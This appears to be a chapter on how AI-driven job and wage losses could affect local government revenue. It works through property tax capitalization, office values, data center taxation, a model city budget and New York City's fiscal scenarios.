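Buyers build the rents, taxes and services they expect in future years into the price they pay for a property today. Economists call this capitalization. Suppose a house would rent for $20,000 a year after upkeep, the local property tax is 1 percent of the price, and buyers want a return of 5 percent a year, which is what they could earn elsewhere. Each year the owner gains $20,000 of housing and pays the tax, so buyers will bid until:

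5% × price = $20,000 − 1% × price

Rearranging this gives the general formula:

price = yearly rental value ÷ (required return + tax rate)

The house is therefore worth $20,000 ÷ 0.06, or about $333,300. If lost salaries reduce what people can pay for housing in the area by 5 percent, the new price depends partly on how the city responds.

| | Before | City keeps its tax rate | City keeps its revenue |
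|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rental value | $20,000 | $19,000 | $19,000 |
| Tax rate | 1% | 1% | 1.064% |
| Price | $333,300 | $316,700 | $313,300 |
| Change in price | | −5% | −6% |
| Yearly tax | $3,333 | $3,167 | $3,333 |

If a city raises its property tax rate to protect its revenue, property prices fall a little further, because buyers offer less when they expect a higher tax bill. Cutting services instead may lower rental values, since families pay more to live near good schools.

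Wallace Oates's *The Effects of Property Taxes and Local Public Spending on Property Values* (1969) compared 53 New Jersey towns. Home values were lower where tax rates were higher, by about two thirds of the present value of the extra taxes, and higher where schools spent more. A town that raised taxes and spent the money on its schools could expect home values to stay about the same.

Later estimates vary widely. *Property Taxes and House Values* (Yinger, Bloom and colleagues, 1988) found that buyers in Massachusetts communities priced in well under half of the tax differences between houses. *New Evidence on Property Tax Capitalization* (Palmon and Smith, 1998) found that buyers in the suburbs of Houston priced in close to the full difference.

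This disagreement changes the example only slightly, and far less than the forecaster's assumption about rental values does. The price would fall by 5 percent if buyers ignored the tax increase and by 6 percent if they priced in all of it.

### Prices can fall before anyone loses a job

The price buyers will pay also depends on the rental value they expect in future years. If they all expected rental value to fall by 5 percent in five years, the price would drop by 3.7 percent today, to about $320,900. If they thought there was an even chance of that fall, the price would drop by about half as much.

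Slower growth in rents can have a large effect on house prices. Suppose buyers expect rental values to rise by 2 percent a year forever, in line with local wages. Subtracting that growth rate from the bottom of the formula makes the same house worth $20,000 ÷ 0.04, or $500,000. If buyers learn that AI will hold growth to 1 percent a year for the next ten years, the price immediately falls by about 8 percent, to $462,000, even though rents are still rising and nobody has been laid off.

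Real buyers don't forecast this accurately, and house prices usually adjust over months or years, so the 8 percent better describes the eventual effect than the effect in the first year. Changes in interest rates could also outweigh it. If buyers began to want a 5.5 percent return instead of 5 percent, the $333,300 house would lose almost 8 percent of its value even if wages didn't change.

Home prices may not fall where land is scarce. Suppose a town has 1,000 homes and 1,300 households that would each pay about $20,000 a year to live there. If 200 households lose their salaries and can no longer pay that much, 1,100 still compete for the 1,000 homes, so rental values need not fall. Shareholders who have grown rich from AI can also pay more for homes than the analysts who left. This is most likely around San Francisco and a few other places where many of these shareholders already live.

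A city with plenty of land and few newcomers has no such queue of buyers. Houses last for decades, so the supply doesn't shrink when demand falls, and prices drop until someone buys the empty ones. Feler and Senses found that house prices fell in this way in places exposed to Chinese imports. A forecast for Columbus therefore needs different house price assumptions from one for Palo Alto.

### Why revenue falls later, and by less

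Revenue from a property tax can change because values change or because officials change the rate:

change in revenue = tax rate × change in value + value × change in tax rate

Assessed values rise automatically once assessors record higher prices, but setting tax rates is a political decision. In *The Connection Between House Price Appreciation and Property Tax Revenues*, Lutz (2008) measured their combined effect using national data going back to the 1970s and records of individual local governments. A rise in house prices had almost no effect on revenue for two years, but the effect grew during the third year and then settled at an elasticity of 0.4. A 10 percent rise in prices therefore eventually brought in 4 percent more revenue, because officials offset the other 60 percent of the potential increase by lowering tax rates.

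That 60 percent applies when prices rise, but forecasting the effects of decoupling also requires an estimate for when they fall, and the evidence on that is mixed. Lutz's estimates mostly suggest that officials raised rates enough to make up for falling prices, but the estimates are imprecise, most of the price declines in the data were small, and one version of the analysis showed large revenue losses. Lutz, Molloy and Shan (2010) found that property tax revenue tended not to fall after the much bigger housing crash that followed. But Goodman (2018) matched house values to tax records from 1998 to 2012 and found that a 10 percent fall in prices reduced revenue by 3 to 4 percent, again after three years.

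A reasonable forecast is therefore that a 10 percent fall in house prices would reduce revenue by between zero and 4 percent, beginning in about the third year. These studies measure how prices and revenue move together. They can't fully separate the effect of house prices from the effects of other changes in a weakening local economy, although the three-year delay makes it less likely that the link is a coincidence.

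Several rules cause the delay. This year's tax usually depends on last year's assessed value. Only about half of the states require assessors to revalue property every year. Maryland revalues property every three years and phases in any increase over the next three. Michigan limits the yearly rise in a property's taxable value to 5 percent or inflation, whichever is lower, so after a long boom many homes are taxed on much less than they are worth. If their market prices then fall, their taxable values can keep rising for years.

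California's Proposition 13, passed in 1978, has the same effect on a larger scale. It limits the basic tax rate to 1 percent and lets a home's taxable value rise by no more than 2 percent a year until the home changes hands. A house bought for $300,000 in 2000 has a taxable value of at most about $502,000 in 2026. If its market price falls from $900,000 to $720,000, the owner's tax doesn't fall. If the owner then sells, the taxable value still rises to $720,000. A neighbor who paid $900,000 last year can ask for a temporary reduction, which would cost local governments $1,800 a year.

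A California forecaster should therefore look at how many homes sold recently and at what prices. Weak house prices would at first slow revenue growth, because fewer homes would be reassessed at sale and each reassessment would add less.

### When the city fixes the total

In many places the property tax is levy-based, meaning the government fixes the total it wants to raise and the rate adjusts to reach it. Falling values then change who pays but don't automatically reduce revenue. The next table shows a city where homes are worth $6 billion and offices $4 billion, before and after offices lose 40 percent of their value.

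| | Before | Rate stays at 1% | Total stays at $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of homes | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Value of offices | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Tax rate | 1% | 1% | 1.19% |
| Tax from homes | $60 million | $60 million | $71.4 million |
| Tax from offices | $40 million | $24 million | $28.6 million |
| Total | $100 million | $84 million | $100 million |

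With a fixed levy, the city loses no property tax revenue and homeowners pay 19 percent more. Whether this can continue depends on how many homeowners still earn their old salaries.

Property tax supplies more than 70 percent of Boston's revenue, and commercial property owners pay more than half of that, according to a 2026 study of five cities by The Pew Charitable Trusts. Massachusetts lets the city collect 2.5 percent more from existing property each year, regardless of changes in value, plus the tax on new buildings. When the values of existing commercial properties fell in fiscal 2025, the city still collected its increase, and taxes on single-family homes rose by more than 10 percent. Mayor Michelle Wu wanted to charge commercial owners more instead, but state law limits how far their tax rate can exceed the residential rate, and legislators declined to lift the cap.

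A fixed levy protects a city from a fall in its tax base, but a limit on the levy's growth can leave the city short of money when the cost of services rises faster. Texas cities need voters' approval to increase their levy by more than 3.5 percent a year. Milwaukee could raise its tax rate whenever property values fell, so its revenue barely depended on them, yet by 2023 it was heading for insolvency. Wisconsin had held down the growth of the city's levy while state aid to local governments shrank by 41 percent after inflation over two decades. The state eventually let Milwaukee levy a sales tax.

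### Offices and the doom loop

AI could reduce demand for offices as well as homes, since an employer that replaces analysts with software needs fewer desks. Remote work is the nearest recent precedent. Gupta, Mittal and Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Work from Home and the Office Real Estate Apocalypse*, estimated that remote work reduced the long-run value of New York City's offices by 46 percent and the value of offices nationwide by $556.8 billion.

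Gupta and colleagues began with leases in 105 American office markets. After inflation, the yearly rent from leases in force fell by about 15 percent between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, mostly because tenants were leasing less space. More than half of the leases in force at the start had still not come up for renewal, so further losses were likely. Few office buildings were sold in those years, so the researchers estimated values with a model of future rents, vacancies and the length of the transition to remote work. In their model, New York's offices were worth on average 46.5 percent less in 2030 than in 2019, and 66.6 percent less if the transition was still under way by then. The best buildings held their value much better than old ones.

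The same economists coined the term "urban doom loop" for what might follow. Falling office values reduce tax revenue, so the city has to raise taxes or cut services. Either makes the city a worse place to live and work, some people and employers leave, and property values fall again. In the house price formula, the tax rate rises while the rental value falls.

The loop can also fade out if each round of losses causes a smaller one. Gupta and colleagues calculate that if New York kept its tax rates unchanged, a 46.5 percent fall in value would eventually cost the city 4.2 percent of its tax revenue. (Commercial property tax supplies 12.4 percent of that revenue, so simple multiplication would give 5.8 percent. They may be applying the fall to only some commercial property.) Suppose every $1 of lost revenue drove away enough people and businesses to cost the city another 30 cents. The losses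 would then shrink with each round and add up to 6 percent of tax revenue. They would grow without limit only if each dollar lost led to at least another dollar lost. The paper doesn't estimate how much additional revenue the city would lose for each dollar lost, which determines whether the losses would level off or keep growing.

So far the loop has been weak. Pew interviewed officials, business groups and local experts in Atlanta, Boston, Dallas, Denver and Milwaukee. Each city looked vulnerable on some measure, but Pew concluded that none had truly entered a doom loop. The last column below is a simple stress test, not Pew's forecast. It multiplies each city's dependence on commercial property tax by a 40 percent fall in the value of all commercial property, with tax rates unchanged.

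| City | Office vacancy, mid-2025 | Share of revenue from commercial property tax, fiscal 2024 | Revenue lost if commercial values fell 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 24.1% | 28.3% | 11.3% |
| Dallas | 21.5% | 23.0% | 9.2% |
| Atlanta | 24.3% | 19.8% | 7.9% |
| Milwaukee | 20.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| Denver | 19.5% | 8.4% | 3.4% |

The stress test is harsh because offices are only part of commercial property and most cities could raise their tax rates. Wider studies that Pew cites found smaller losses. Moody's Ratings estimated that a sharp fall in commercial or office values would cost most cities less than 2 percent of their revenue. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy studied 135 cities and found that remote work reduced their revenue-raising capacity by an average of 2.9 percent.

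Denver's small exposure in the table is misleading because the city gets 56 percent of its general revenue from sales taxes and only 12 percent from property taxes. When office workers stayed home, downtown shops and restaurants lost customers, and downtown's share of sales tax revenue shrank. Denver then faced a $200 million budget gap for 2026 and laid off 169 workers, though rapid growth in its own spending also contributed. A forecast of what empty offices cost a city should include the sales tax lost from nearby businesses.

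### Whether the losses are only late

Sarah Sullivant of S&P Global Ratings told Pew that "nobody's calling it a doom loop anymore." Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who helped coin the term, disagrees. In a 2026 interview with Columbia Business School, where he teaches, he said owners of office buildings were defaulting on their mortgages every day and called the situation "a slow-moving train wreck."

Both could be right, because it takes years for an empty office to reduce a city's property tax revenue. Suppose a law firm replaces half of its junior lawyers with AI in 2027, but its lease runs until 2031, so the landlord collects full rent until then. The assessor records the lower rent in 2032, and the tax bill falls in 2033. Many lenders have lengthened the delay by extending loans that landlords couldn't repay, which avoids forced sales that would reveal the buildings' real value.

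Assessment methods can hide a fall in value for even longer. Most cities value an office by dividing its yearly income by a percentage that the assessor sets, known as the capitalization rate. A building that earns $9 million a year would have sold for $200 million in 2019, when investors wanted a return of about 4.5 percent, and for $100 million in 2023, when they wanted 9 percent. An assessor who used 9 percent throughout would have valued it at $100 million in both years, so the tax bill would have stayed the same but doubled as a share of the building's market value. Columbia Business School reports that Van Nieuwerburgh sees this effective doubling of tax rates on New York's offices. The city's revenue looks stable for now, but owners have a growing reason to appeal their assessments or stop paying.

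Two research groups estimated in 2025 that Boston's commercial property values could fall 35 to 45 percent after inflation by fiscal 2029, which would cost the city about $1.7 billion over the period unless it raised its tax rates. Civic leaders dispute the details, but most told Pew that office values had not yet stopped falling.

In Manhattan, by contrast, tenants leased nearly 31 million square feet of offices in 2025, almost a third more than in 2024, and leasing accelerated in early 2026, according to the New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (2026). Bank of America renewed and expanded its lease, American Express took space in a new tower at the World Trade Center, and AI companies were also looking for offices. Large employers rarely sign long leases for desks they expect to leave empty, so this leasing is evidence that their executives don't expect white-collar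 employment to collapse rapidly.

Leasing is weaker evidence about the tax base because the figures include renewals and don't subtract the space that other tenants give up. Activity was strongest in the best buildings, which also did well during the shift to remote work while older ones emptied. Employers can also misjudge how many people they will need in 2035 as easily as anyone else.

Remote work also differed from decoupling because people who worked from home kept their salaries, and many of them wanted bigger houses. In most cities homes bring in more property tax than commercial buildings do, and high home prices made up for weak office values. Atlanta, where almost a quarter of office space was vacant, budgeted for $389 million of property tax in fiscal 2026, up from $281 million three years earlier. If AI eliminated these workers' salaries as well as their need for offices, their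 households would have less to spend on houses, and home and office values could fall together. Forecasters who use the years since 2020 as a guide to AI's effects should first take out the rise in home prices.

Turning empty offices into apartments could help a downtown recover without restoring much of the lost property tax revenue. Boston taxes homes at a lower rate than offices, and its incentive for conversions cuts a building's property tax by up to 75 percent for 29 years.

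### What a data center pays

Employers spend some of the money they save on salaries on computing, which requires data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more data centers than anywhere else. It expects them to bring in nearly $1.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in June 2027, or 40 percent of its general fund, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026). Slides from a local civic group, Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), attribute 45 percent of the county's local taxes and 69 percent of the growth in those taxes to data centers.

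County officials say the county receives about $26 in tax from data centers for every $1 of services it provides to them, Columbia Gorge News reported. Over nine years the county has cut its tax rate on real estate from 1.145 percent to 0.805 percent. A cut of that size would raise the price of the house with a rental value of $20,000 by about 6 percent, so homeowners gain from the data centers through both a lower tax bill and a more valuable house.

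Most of the property tax revenue from data centers comes from their equipment. Loudoun taxes servers at $4.15 per $100 of taxable value, about five times its rate on land and buildings, according to Blue Ridge Leader. But servers age quickly, and the county reduces their taxable value each year. Ashley, a blogger who draws on a state study, reports that $150 million of equipment would yield $9.3 million in tax over five years in Loudoun. That total matches a schedule that values the equipment at 50% of its purchase price in the first year and lowers that share by ten percentage points each year.

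| Year | Taxable share of purchase price | Tax on $150 million of servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $3.1 million |
| 2 | 40% | $2.5 million |
| 3 | 30% | $1.9 million |
| 4 | 20% | $1.2 million |
| 5 | 10% | $0.6 million |
| Total | | $9.3 million |

The revenue therefore depends on data centers continuing to buy new servers. If they bought $150 million of equipment every year, the county would collect $9.3 million a year from the five generations in use. If they then stopped buying, it would collect $6.2 million the next year and $3.7 million the year after. That 60 percent fall in two years is faster than the fall in property tax after an ordinary house price crash.

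Loudoun has already experienced a mild version of this. Data Center Dynamics reported that the county overestimated its revenue one year because operators upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, mainly due to problems with the electric grid. The county's more cautious forecast the next year was too low. County Administrator Tim Hemstreet has warned that an industry downturn, or new technology that made today's data centers obsolete, could create "a huge budget problem very quickly," Bisnow reported.

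An AI bust would therefore hurt Loudoun more than decoupling, in which companies would keep installing servers there. The county's supervisors seem to have recognized the danger. According to the Loudoun Coalition, they passed the fiscal 2027 budget unanimously, knowing that the building boom will end, and are using some of the data center revenue to pay for roads and schools instead of borrowing. Mainz used its vaccine windfall in much the same way. But Loudoun's spending has also been growing quickly, and taxable home values rose by only 2 percent in 2026, so homeowners could not easily make up for lost data center revenue.

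### Why the gain rarely lands where the jobs were

A data center brings in a lot of tax but needs few people. A typical building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, according to *Data Centers in Virginia*, a study by the state legislature's audit commission (JLARC). Around 1,500 people may work on the site at the height of construction, which usually takes 12 to 18 months. A place that gains a data center therefore adds to its tax base without adding many taxpayers. When AI replaces an office full of analysts, the data center that does their work may be in another place, where the analysts' local government can't tax it.

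Companies choose data center sites for their land, electricity and fiber-optic cables. Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties have 80 percent of Virginia's data center industry. JLARC expects AI to spread the industry out somewhat, because servers that train large models don't need to be near users. This is likely to favor rural areas with cheap land and spare power over the downtowns where the office jobs are.

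Competition for data centers also reduces the tax revenue that winning localities collect. Equipment worth $150 million yields $9.3 million over five years in Loudoun but $2.0 million in Mecklenburg County, in southern Virginia, according to Ashley. The Fredericksburg Free Press reported that localities around Fredericksburg agreed on a rate of $1.25 per $100 for data center computers, less than a third of Loudoun's.

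States also give up revenue on data centers. Virginia exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment, generally if they invest $150 million and create 50 jobs. The exemption has saved the industry at least $2.7 billion, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). At Northern Virginia's 6 percent sales tax, the exemption on $150 million of servers is worth $9 million, almost as much as Loudoun collects in property tax on them over five years. Most of that $9 million would have gone to the state, which funds services statewide, while the property tax stays in the county. Without the exemption, some data centers would have gone to other states, so ending it would raise less than the industry saves. In 2026, Virginia's lawmakers kept the exemption but imposed a temporary tax on data centers' electricity use, which could raise up to $1.2 billion.

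When an analyst earning $250,000 loses a job in Columbus, the city loses $6,250 a year in wage tax. At Loudoun's average yield, taxing about $500,000 of servers would replace that revenue, as long as the owner kept renewing them. At Mecklenburg's yield, it would take more than $2.3 million of servers. Columbus itself couldn't replace the revenue this way, because Ohio abolished its property tax on general business equipment years ago. The city and its schools could tax only a data center's land and building, and only if they hadn't granted an exemption to attract the project.

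Many communities no longer want data centers. The share of Virginia voters who would be comfortable with one in their community fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in 2026, according to The Commonwealth Institute. Virginia senators from both parties want to pause new projects while the state studies their effects on water, electricity and communities. The institute also counts at least 14 other states where lawmakers have considered limiting or ending data center development. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, an early list for the year, included at least five local measures in California, Michigan, Nevada and Wisconsin.

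In Janesville, Wisconsin, a data center campus could add to the tax base near where jobs were lost. A developer had proposed the $8 billion project on the site of a former General Motors plant. A measure on the November 3 ballot would require voters' approval for any project costing more than $450 million on the undeveloped parts of the site, Ballotpedia reported. A forecaster should count the revenue from a planned data center only once it has local approval and a grid connection, and should then check which tax exemptions apply.

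## Adding up revenue and spending: a worked budget and New York City's forecast

To tell whether a city can pay its bills, a forecaster has to add up the losses forecast for each tax, work out when each one arrives and compare the total with what services will cost. An imaginary city with round numbers is the easiest place to start.

### A city with $1,000 million of taxes

Suppose a city collects $1,000 million a year in taxes, 60 percent of it from property. AI replaces many of its best-paid workers. Total wages fall by 7 percent, taxable sales by 4 percent, home values by 5 percent and office values by 20 percent, while data centers and the other tax bases hold their value.

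The loss depends on what happens to property tax rates. Officials might leave rates alone, or raise them enough to replace 60 percent of the lost property tax revenue, which is roughly the share Goodman found was replaced after house prices fell. If the tax is levy-based, rates rise until the city collects the same total as before.

| $ million a year | Before | Change if tax rates stay the same | Change if officials make up 60% | Change with a fixed levy |
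|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property tax on homes | 350 | −17.5 | +3.6 | +17.7 |
| Property tax on offices | 200 | −40.0 | −29.8 | −23.0 |
| Property tax on data centers | 50 | 0 | +3.2 | +5.3 |
| Sales tax | 200 | −8.0 | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Wage tax | 100 | −7.0 | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| Other taxes | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | −72.5 | −38.0 | −15.0 |

If tax rates stay the same, the city eventually loses $72.5 million a year, but the $57.5 million of that from property tax takes longer to show up. In the first year or two, the city loses only the $15 million from wage and sales taxes, or 1.5 percent of its revenue, which looks like the loss from an ordinary slow year.

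The wage tax accounts for less than a tenth of the eventual loss, even though lost wages caused all of it. An error in the forecast for offices would therefore change the total much more than an error in the forecast for wage tax. If office values fell by 40 percent instead of 20, the total loss would rise to $112.5 million. Doubling the fall in wages would add only $7 million directly, though it would probably reduce sales and home values as well.

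With a fixed levy, the city loses just $15 million, because property owners pay the rest. Homeowners pay 5 percent more on homes worth 5 percent less, and some have lost their salaries. Data center owners pay almost 11 percent more.

These figures leave out state aid, which for American localities as a whole equals roughly three quarters of their own tax revenue. If this city received a typical amount and the state cut that aid by 5 percent, the city would lose more than $35 million, over twice its loss of wage and sales tax.

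### Why services can cost more in a richer economy

In 1967 the economist William Baumol predicted that city budgets would keep rising because productivity is hard to raise in schools, hospitals and similar services. Economists now call this problem Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose a furniture worker and a teacher each earn $60,000. The furniture worker makes 1,000 chairs a year, so each chair costs $60 in labor. The teacher has 25 pupils, so teaching each one costs $2,400. Better machines let the furniture worker make 2,000 chairs a year, and competition for workers doubles the wage to $120,000. The labor in a chair still costs $60. The school has to pay its teachers about $120,000 too, or they will leave for other work, but each teacher still has 25 pupils. Teaching a pupil now costs about $4,800, although the school is no less efficient.

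Cost disease depends on rising wages, so decoupling might relieve it. A city could find it easier to hire if private employers offered lower pay. But the 7 percent fall in the imaginary city's total wages comes mostly from lost jobs, and people who kept their jobs might earn as much as before. Union contracts also fix many city workers' pay for several years. If the city spends $600 million on staff, skipping one 3 percent raise would save about $18 million a year, but the city would have to negotiate the change.

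Some city staff could become much more expensive. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI raises wages by 34 percent outside cognitive occupations, including for firefighters, bus drivers and sanitation workers. A city that spends $150 million on these workers would need another $51 million to keep up with private employers. A forecast should therefore apply the same pay assumptions to city staff as to taxpayers.

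### The budget equation

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modeled taxes and services together for the 27 countries of the European Union. They began with an accounting equation that measures every amount as a share of the economy's output:

deficit = public services − labor tax rate × labor share − capital tax rate × capital share − consumption tax rate × private consumption − everything else

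The deficit excludes interest on debt. "Everything else" means other taxes minus pensions, cash benefits and other spending, which the economists assume grow as fast as output. EU governments tax labor income at about 37 percent and capital income at about 20 percent, so they lose roughly 17 cents of revenue when one euro of income moves from workers to owners. The deficit then grows unless public services shrink as a share of the economy.

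In the main scenario, machines and software take over another 5 percent of private-sector tasks and another 2.5 percent of public-service tasks. Each of these tasks initially costs 20 percent less than it did with workers. The results depend on whether governments expand services as residents grow richer or freeze them at today's level. The table applies the equation to both cases, using the study's tax rates and results.

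| % of output | Before | Services grow with demand | Services frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | 18.3 | 18.4 | 16.3 |
| Tax on labor | 19.2 | 17.5 | 17.3 |
| Tax on capital | 9.4 | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| Tax on consumption | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| Change in the deficit | | +0.9 | −1.5 |

The taxes far exceed spending on services because they also pay for pensions and cash benefits. If services grow with demand, the deficit rises by nearly 1 percent of output even though the economy is 12 percent larger. If governments freeze services, the deficit falls by 1.5 percent of output, but residents then have 17 percent more private goods and no more health care or schooling, which voters might not accept. Governments could expand services by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, but residents would want 11.3 percent.

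Cost disease adds less than 0.1 percent of output to the deficit, because wages rise by only 2.8 percent in this scenario and the cost of services by 1.5 percent. Nearly all of the increase in the deficit comes from the gap between tax rates on labor and capital, which also explains why the deficit rises by 1.4 percent of output in Slovakia but only 0.4 percent in Luxembourg. By the same reasoning, Missouri, which exempts capital gains, would be more vulnerable than California.

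Automating public services faster increases the deficit if services grow with demand. The deficit rises by 0.83 percent of output if only the private sector automates and by 0.92 percent if public services keep pace. Each service becomes cheaper, but the economy also grows, so residents want more services, and all of the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital. AI that makes public workers more productive without replacing them, for example by helping teachers prepare lessons, reduces the deficit in the model.

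Wages rise in the main scenario, so it isn't decoupling. In a version where businesses can't add to their equipment, wages fall by 9 to 10 percent and public services become cheaper. The deficit then rises by about 0.5 percent of output if services grow with demand, but falls by 0.3 percent of output if governments freeze services. Output measured in private goods stops growing, however, so this version isn't decoupling either.

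Ownership matters more for American states. If foreigners own all the new machines and software and pay tax only at home, the deficit rises by 2.9 percent of output whether or not governments freeze services. If governments can tax the income where the machines operate, the deficit rises by 0.8 percent of output if services grow and 0.2 percent if they are frozen. Most states fall between these cases because the owners of AI companies live elsewhere but states can tax part of the companies' profits.

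A forecaster can adapt the equation to a state by using that state's tax rates. Suppose a state collects 5 percent of wages and an average of 2 percent of capital income. If the labor share fell by 4.5 points, as it does in the main scenario, the state's revenue would fall by 0.14 percent of its output. State taxes equal about 5 percent of national output, so this loss would be almost 3 percent of a typical state's tax revenue. The state might still collect more dollars than before if its economy had grown.

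### What AI could save, and who would need help

Bastani and colleagues assume that everyone who wants a job has one, so their estimates leave out the cost of supporting unemployed people and are too optimistic if AI causes lasting unemployment. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings Institution working paper, considers this cost for the federal government. An exceptional productivity boom could reduce the federal deficit by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036, but more than half of that gain could disappear. Possible reasons are aid to displaced workers, lower taxes on capital, longer lives, higher interest rates and an AI arms race.

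States and cities would share the cost of supporting displaced workers, though they would not pay for longer retirements or an arms race the way the federal government would. Medicaid would cost states more as people lost their employers' health insurance. Cities may have to spend more on shelters, rent assistance and training. If 10,000 people in the imaginary city lost their jobs and each needed $1,000 a year of local help, the city would spend another $10 million a year.

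AI might also make government cheaper to run. Agrawal and Fox expect it to help governments collect taxes, prepare budgets and deliver services, partly by giving them information they lacked. But they conclude that the savings depend critically on labor-intensive sectors such as schools. They also expect large governments to benefit more because they have more data, which would make cooperation between states more valuable.

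Suppose the imaginary city spends $400 million a year on teachers, police officers and other front-line staff and $200 million on office staff. If AI reduced the cost of office staff by 15 percent, including the cost of the software, the city would save $30 million a year. Cutting the cost of front-line staff by 5 percent would save another $20 million, but the city would need larger classes or fewer officers unless AI could do part of the front-line work.

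That will be difficult in schools. Third Way's *Optimizing AI's Role in K-12 Education* quotes the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, as saying that technology should never replace human interaction. It also reports that most parents and students believe AI harms critical thinking. Policing also needs many people. New York's police department accounts for 9 percent of the city's budget but 16 percent of its workforce, according to Phenomenal World (2025).

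A more optimistic opinion article in City Journal argues that tools already on sale could deliver the performance gains cities need to avoid long-term financial trouble. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* gives reason to doubt this, because earlier automated tools in state and local government did not simply make workers more productive.

Saving time with AI may not save money. If software saves each caseworker an hour a day and the city keeps all its caseworkers, residents may get faster decisions, but the payroll stays the same. Demand could also grow. Researchers at the think tank New America expect AI to make it easier for residents to contact their governments, which could overwhelm agencies with requests, according to Route Fifty's *AI risks creating a 'demand machine' for governments, report warns* (2026). A budget should count a saving only when the city has decided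 which posts to leave vacant or which contracts to end.

The next table adds these amounts to the imaginary city's revenue losses. It assumes that the budget balanced before AI, that the city doesn't expand its services and that savings arrive only after a few years, as office staff retire or leave.

| $ million a year | First two years | Later, tax rates unchanged | Later, fixed levy |
|---|---|---|---|
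| Wage and sales tax | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Property tax | 0 | −57.5 | 0 |
| Extra help for residents | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Savings on office staff | 0 | +30 | +30 |
| Surplus or deficit | −25 | −52.5 | +5 |

The same fall in wages can leave the city with a large lasting deficit or a small surplus. The surplus disappears if AI saves less than 12.5 percent of office staff costs, if residents want more services, or if the state cuts its aid by 5 percent.

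### New York City's five scenarios

New York City taxes wages, investment income, business profits, sales and property, so it could both lose and gain a great deal from AI. In May 2026, the New York City Comptroller published five scenarios for the city through 2030. The office took four from the forecasting company Moody's Analytics, estimated what each would mean for New York and added a more severe one called AI Shockwave.

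The baseline scenario, AI-Empowered Economy, forecasts moderate growth. The city adds about 52,000 private jobs a year, total wages grow about 4 percent a year, and the taxes in the forecast rise from $43.6 billion in fiscal 2026 to $49.2 billion in fiscal 2030. The table compares the other scenarios with this baseline. Some of the differences come from adding up the office's yearly figures.

| Scenario | Probability | Private jobs, end of 2030 | Total wages, 2030 | Wall Street profits, 2026–2030 | City revenue, fiscal 2026–2030 |
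|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Empowered Economy | 35% | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| AI Falls Flat | 25% | About the same | −2% | −$52 billion | −$9 billion |
| Job Replacement | 20% | −96,000 | −2.5% | +$14 billion | −$5.5 billion |
| Productivity Boon | 15% | +28,000 | +3.4% | +$72 billion | +$8 billion |
| AI Shockwave | 5% | −247,000 | −7% | −$26 billion | −$14 billion |

Weighting each result by its probability gives an average loss of about $2.8 billion, a little over 1 percent of baseline revenue. AI Falls Flat, in which the investment boom collapses and share prices drop by nearly 35 percent, contributes more to this average than Job Replacement and AI Shockwave combined. On these probabilities, disappointing returns on AI investment are a larger risk to New York's revenue over the next few years than AI replacing workers.

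The probabilities are judgments, however. The comptroller's office gave AI Shockwave a 5 percent chance by lowering the baseline's probability from Moody's 40 percent to 35 percent, because AI investment and computer use had been growing quickly. Moving another 10 percentage points from the baseline to AI Shockwave would raise the average loss to about $4.3 billion.

The five-year totals also don't show that the loss in AI Falls Flat is mostly temporary, while Job Replacement looks more like a structural deficit. Under AI Falls Flat, the revenue shortfall against the baseline shrinks from $4.2 billion in fiscal 2027 to $0.6 billion in fiscal 2030. Under Job Replacement, it grows from $0.1 billion to $2.2 billion over the same period. If the fiscal 2030 shortfalls persisted, Job Replacement's cumulative loss would become the larger of the two after about two more years.

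### Job Replacement and AI Shockwave

In the Job Replacement scenario, AI quickly takes over routine office work. The city's private sector loses 13,600 jobs during 2026 and then grows more slowly than in the baseline. Companies save money on staff, so Wall Street profits stay above the baseline every year and business taxes hold up well. Personal income tax loses the most revenue. Total revenue never falls from one year to the next, but it barely grows for three years.

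Well-paid workers fare much worse in the AI Shockwave scenario. The city loses more than 110,000 private jobs in 2027, nearly three fifths of them in office-based industries such as finance, law and information. Total wages hardly grow in 2027 and don't grow at all in 2028. Revenue from the taxes in the forecast falls furthest below the baseline in fiscal 2029, when the gap is $5 billion, or 11 percent.

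Companies save on salaries at first, but so many people lose well-paid jobs that consumer spending weakens and profits fall too. Wall Street profits decline for three straight years, so the city can't replace lost wage tax with tax on profits. The $14 billion loss therefore reflects both weak wages and a downturn in finance, and using it to estimate the cost of decoupling alone would be misleading.

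The Job Replacement scenario isn't a clear case of decoupling either. Wages keep growing by more than 3 percent a year after 2026, and the national labor share falls by 0.7 percentage points by 2030, the same as in the baseline. Even in the AI Shockwave scenario, the labor share falls by only 1.5 points, a tenth of the fall in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

None of the five scenarios combines stagnant wages with booming share prices. American share prices rise by 5.1 percent a year in the baseline, 3.7 percent in Job Replacement and 2.2 percent in AI Shockwave. Weaker share prices reduce tax on investment gains, which probably helps explain why revenue in Job Replacement ends up 4.5 percent below the baseline when wages are only 2.5 percent below it.

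Comptroller Mark Levine fears something close to that missing combination. He told City & State (2026) that the gains from AI might go to people who own stock and not to people who live on wages. The same pattern has raised California's revenue despite weak hiring. New York City's revenue might therefore hold up better under this combination than in AI Shockwave, at least until share prices stopped rising. A forecaster could test this by combining AI Shockwave's wages with Productivity Boon's profits and share prices.

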